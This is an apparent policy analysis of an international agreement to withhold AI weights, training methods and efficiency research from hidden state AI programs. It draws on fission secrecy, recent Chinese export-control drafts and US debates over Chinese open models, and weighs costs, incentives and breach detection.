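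The history of fission research also shows that withholding results can matter even when it starts late. The basic discovery was widely known by 1939, but a few results from the following year could still be kept secret. Most AI methods and many strong models are already public, so the comparable opportunity is a future design change as important as the Transformer. Someone would have to recognize that change before it was published, but the two Berkeley physicists didn't see what their own paper implied, and the NSA's specialists missed the importance of a grant application in their own field.

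The people who kept the fission secret also trusted one another. Szilard's plan excluded the dictatorships, and friendly laboratories shared results only among themselves. In a treaty between the United States and China, the government most able to hide a program might also appoint some of the reviewers. Its officials would see the withheld papers before anyone else, so withholding them would work better against third countries than against the treaty's main members.

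Fear of Germany led physicists to withhold research, which they had refused to do a year earlier, and Breit made this easier to accept by promising them credit later. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who could not publish. Academic AI researchers would probably need something similar. Companies would need less persuading to keep methods secret, but they would want assurance that rivals were doing the same.

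Withholding research for long enough may be the hardest condition to meet. American physicists withheld fission research for about five years. In the spring of 1946, the army asked *Physical Review* to publish the withheld work wherever this would not endanger national security (APS News, 2024). The flu papers were delayed by about half a year. A hidden AI program might need more than a decade to catch up, and MIRI's halt could last even longer. Nuclear weapon design has stayed officially secret for that long, but only with the support of criminal law and government laboratories. Even then, three newcomers produced a design in three years from published material.

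## How governments and laboratories could agree to publish less

An agreement to publish less could affect only work that is still unpublished. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that American export controls work only at certain chokepoints, and that the last of these for a finished model is its release.

A hidden program would keep whatever was public when an agreement took effect, and every month of negotiation would add to it. The talks could make this worse if developers hurried to release models before a deadline. When China proposed export controls on AI in October 2026, it required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it published the draft, long before the final rules could take effect.

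### What an agreement could cover

| What developers withhold | Who would have to cooperate | What a hidden program would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of new leading models | Perhaps a few dozen companies | Better base models, teachers and research assistants |
| Full training recipes and datasets | Those companies, and nonprofits such as Ai2 | A tested way to train its own base models |
| Efficiency methods | Thousands of researchers, many at universities | Many small gains and an occasional large one |
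| Methods for training on scattered or consumer chips | A small group of specialists | Ways to spread its work over sites too small to find |

Weights are the easiest to regulate because a developer either posts the file or doesn't, and only companies that can pay for very large training runs have weights worth withholding. Officials would also have better evidence about weights than about training, because testers can measure a finished model's abilities before its release.

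Efficiency methods are the hardest results to cover in an agreement, because the next one could come from almost any university and most bring only small gains on their own. An agreement could ask researchers to submit for review only results that cut training compute by, say, a factor of three or more. That would cover another advance like the Transformer, if its discoverers recognized its importance. But the threshold would give researchers a reason to understate their gains, which they now have a reason to exaggerate.

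Research on scattered training is a better target for publishing limits, because it helps hidden programs more than it helps most honest developers. With good enough methods, a state could split 10,000 chips among a hundred ordinary buildings, each drawing about 100 kilowatts. MIRI expects inspectors to start having serious difficulty with sites of about that size. A company with one enormous data center has less use for such methods. Some companies link several data centers for a single run, though, and a rule would have to allow that.

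### Who would decide

At present each developer decides for itself what to release, and their standards differ. Özcan and colleagues note that in mid-2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of ability. Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Government institutes such as AISI would set thresholds, and a developer could write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its model meets them. A proposal in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would add a commercial incentive by letting companies into the American market only if their models pass tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control.

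Such tests would do little about hidden programs, because they measure the danger of misuse. A model with no useful knowledge of viruses may still be excellent at AI engineering. Testers would have to measure how much a model speeds up AI research, and tests for this exist. IFP, an American think tank, suggests thresholds for the riskiest AI research that AI systems do themselves, and governments could set similar ones for releases. This would be difficult because the skills that make a model good at AI research also make it good at programming, which many customers want.

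A joint agreement would also need a body that both governments accept. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China, since a small council can change the rules more quickly. The council would need a way to let most papers through unread, because AI researchers post more papers on an ordinary day than cryptographers published in a whole year during the period when the NSA reviewed their work.

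### China's tiers

Chinese scholars have proposed restricting some open-source releases. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing, of Nankai University, presented in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court. For basic open-source technology, developers would only have to notify the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would fall under export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as any whose weights could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

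Chinese officials were considering limits too. In mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released, according to Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), thought that Beijing wanted the kind of control over releases that Washington had begun to exercise. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that the leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to close their models, though it warns that this may not last. President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a speech that July, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight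 Models?*, judged in August that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

The draft of 16 October was milder than the meetings had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of controlled exports (summarised in English in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The ministry would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and restrict others, such as AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. But companies that openly publish restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, and the controls would not cover anything already public through papers or open releases, according to 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua.

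Within six days DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft.

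The draft has its priorities the wrong way round for limiting hidden programs. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would come under the export controls, while one that posted the same model publicly would get its licence almost at once. The people running a hidden program would much prefer the public copy. Still, the ministry now has a register of what companies plan to release, and it could presumably make approval harder if it changed its mind.

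### Washington's argument about Chinese models

The American debate has mostly been about whether Americans should use Chinese models. It became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had trained it using Anthropic's models and restricted Nvidia chips. CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes two camps. One wanted to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models, while the other thought this would help only the expensive closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defended the use of excellent open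 models (Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*). People often run open models on Nvidia chips.

The administration eventually defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model through distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Instead of a ban, officials discussed procurement rules, public pressure on American companies and threats to put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, the Entity List (Axios, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). By mid-October they had blacklisted nobody over distillation, and Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found no comprehensive new federal policy on it. None of these measures would stop a hidden program from downloading an open-weight model. They could reduce the supply of such models only indirectly, if Chinese companies lost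 so many American customers that publishing was no longer profitable.

American officials have intervened more directly with closed models. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Cheung and Wang note that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

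### Delay, private sharing or a ban

An agreement could let researchers publish everything after a fixed wait. If software improves tenfold a year, a two-year wait would set a hidden program back further than permanent filtering, which would add only about a year and a half to its lag. This assumes that nobody outside rediscovers the methods during the wait, which is a strong assumption because several groups often arrive at the most useful ideas at about the same time.

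A delay would also work for weights. If every developer waited a year, the best downloadable model would be about 16 to 18 months behind the best closed one instead of four to six. Authors would lose less than under a ban, because they would eventually get credit. China's commerce ministry plans something similar without a fixed date. It says it will remove technologies from its control list as they become outdated (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

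Members of an agreement could instead exchange withheld work privately, so that safety researchers and inspectors on all sides could still use it. China already offers a version of this, promising easier exports of the technology needed for cooperation within the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. But private sharing would not slow a member that cheated.

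If only publishing were banned, researchers would keep making discoveries, which would leak through staff and accumulate inside governments. For this reason, MIRI would ban the research as well, though that would have much greater downsides.

### States and authors outside the agreement

A few countries outside the agreement could undo much of its effect. If software improved threefold a year, strictly confining researchers everywhere would hold the AI Futures Project's hidden program back for about 34 years. That would fall to about 16 years if countries outside the agreement did 30% of the research and 67% of that research reached the program. With filtering, the lag would fall only from 10.3 years to 9.1, partly because filtering achieves less to begin with.

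Fewer countries could undermine an agreement on weights than one on papers. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models in August, so an agreement that included China and the United States would cover nearly all of the leading models now available. Other countries could eventually replace them, but they would need tens of thousands of chips, and members could make chip sales conditional on joining. Members would have much less leverage over papers, because a mathematician in a non-member country can publish without their chips or permission.

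Governments and laboratories would have even less control over individuals. Websites that host models and papers could remove forbidden ones, but other sites would host copies, so removal would mostly inconvenience ordinary users.

### Whether company secrecy has held anyone back

Falling scores on Stanford's transparency index suggest that leading companies have already cut what they disclose without any agreement. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The score of the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

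The fall in the average score exaggerates the drop in disclosure, because the researchers made the 2025 measures stricter and added four low-scoring companies. Without those four, the average would have been just under 50, down from 58 a year earlier. The index also counts matters such as energy use, which are irrelevant to a hidden program. Still, other evidence also suggests that companies are disclosing less. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM.

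There is no sign that open models have fallen further behind closed ones, as they should have if this secrecy worked. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed by five to 22 months, depending on the task, while most estimates from 2026 lie between two and ten months. The methods differ too much to prove that the gap narrowed, but a large widening would probably have shown up, unless the most advanced closed models were unreleased.

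One explanation is that developers of open models kept publishing for each other while the closed companies published less. Distillation also gave followers some of the benefit of methods they never saw, and the followers kept buying chips, which a hidden program could do only with difficulty. The experience of 2024 to 2026 shows that secrecy at a few leading companies does little to slow followers when capable competitors publish. It is weak evidence about how an agreement that included those competitors would work, but it suggests that an agreement without them would be nearly useless.

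### What restraint would cost

If developers published less, outsiders could check less of their work. Safety researchers need weights to study a model's internal workings or to see how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and developers would decide who could get the weights of new models. Some of this loss is avoidable, because the public can learn what a model does without learning how to make one. IFP wants companies to publish information about how far AI is automating their research, and wants Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. A ban on publishing methods could allow all of this. Some safety reports would still reveal something about methods, since a report that a new training approach led to dangerous behavior also shows rivals that the approach works.

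Poorer countries would lose the chance to run new models themselves. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, and that users in Africa and Latin America adopted the Chinese models quickly. Even Singapore, which is rich, built a recent national model on Alibaba's Qwen. These countries could still buy access to closed models, but a foreign company or government can cut that access off, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. Older open models would keep working, so the loss would start small and grow. Its economic size is hard to estimate, so Özcan and colleagues use a figure for open science as a whole, which a European Commission study put at €65–95 billion a year for the EU.

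Free speech protections would limit what the United States could promise. American courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance, and the 1979 order that blocked *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb lasted only months. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring a license to publish encryption code violated the First Amendment, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Weights might get less protection than papers because they are numbers that people don't normally read. Companies could voluntarily agree to withhold research, but such agreements between competitors could break antitrust law. The Chinese government faces no comparable obstacle, so it might have less trouble than the American government making its citizens comply.

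Publishing less would also make hidden sites harder to assess, because inspectors judge how dangerous a site could be partly from what researchers have shown to be possible. If a known method needs 10,000 chips to train a given model, a site with 500 is a minor worry. If an unpublished method needs only 400, the same site is an emergency, and inspectors who haven't seen the method won't know. MIRI's limits would have to fall as methods improved, so someone on the inspecting side would need access to the withheld results, and each additional reader could leak them. Estimates of the general rate of progress, such as Scher's, would also become less reliable, because companies would disclose even less about how they train their models.

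Withholding weights might also help a hidden program. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. If he is right, withholding weights would speed up the leading companies, and some of their progress would leak to the hidden program. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes his claim, and his employer competes with open models.

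### Why each side would rather publish

Chinese companies publish weights because it brings them customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, until DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from services. Openness also reduces distrust among American customers. Without it, he said, "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's own servers. Openness also brings free improvements. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models that outsiders have built from Alibaba's Qwen and describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

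A company that stopped alone would hand these benefits to its rivals. An agreement could prevent that if all the rivals joined, but China would give up more than the United States. The best American models are already closed, so their developers would lose almost nothing by promising not to open them. Chinese companies would lose their main way into foreign markets, and Beijing would lose a source of influence among poorer states. An engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang another argument against stopping. Most people, the engineer said, lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument overlooks a third state that could run the models on a large stock of hidden chips.

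China would presumably want something in return, and chips are the obvious thing to offer. Selling it more chips could add to a hidden stock, but the trade might still be worthwhile. If the sales doubled the stock in the AI Futures Project's example, the 10.3-year lag under filtered publication would shrink by about 16 months, less than half the time that filtering had added.

The companies' interests may also change without a treaty. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing its weights. Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in early 2026, in which engineers wanted to release everything and managers cared more about revenue. If the managers' view wins at enough companies, they will release fewer open models, and an agreement would be easier to reach.

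### How a breach would show

Forbidden weights would be published openly, so other parties could download the model the same day, test whether it exceeds the agreed level and compare it with the developer's earlier work. An anonymous release would be harder to trace, but few organizations could have trained a leading model. Papers are harder to judge because an author can claim to have found a method independently, and that may be true, as it was with public-key cryptography.

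Private breaches would leave much less evidence. A government could let its companies withhold their research, as the agreement required, and then pass it to its own secret program, which inspectors could not see from outside. Inspectors could look for staff who move to unexplained jobs, or offer protection to whistleblowers. They could also keep dated copies of withheld papers, each with small deliberate differences, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its reader, much as RAND suggests for companies. But these differences would not help trace a leak by an engineer who had memorized the main idea.

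Retaliation would also be difficult. In most agreements, a party that catches another cheating can stop complying. Here that would mean publishing, which would give new methods to every hidden program, including the cheater's. The parties would need to agree in advance on a penalty that affects only the offender, such as cutting off its access to chips or closed models.
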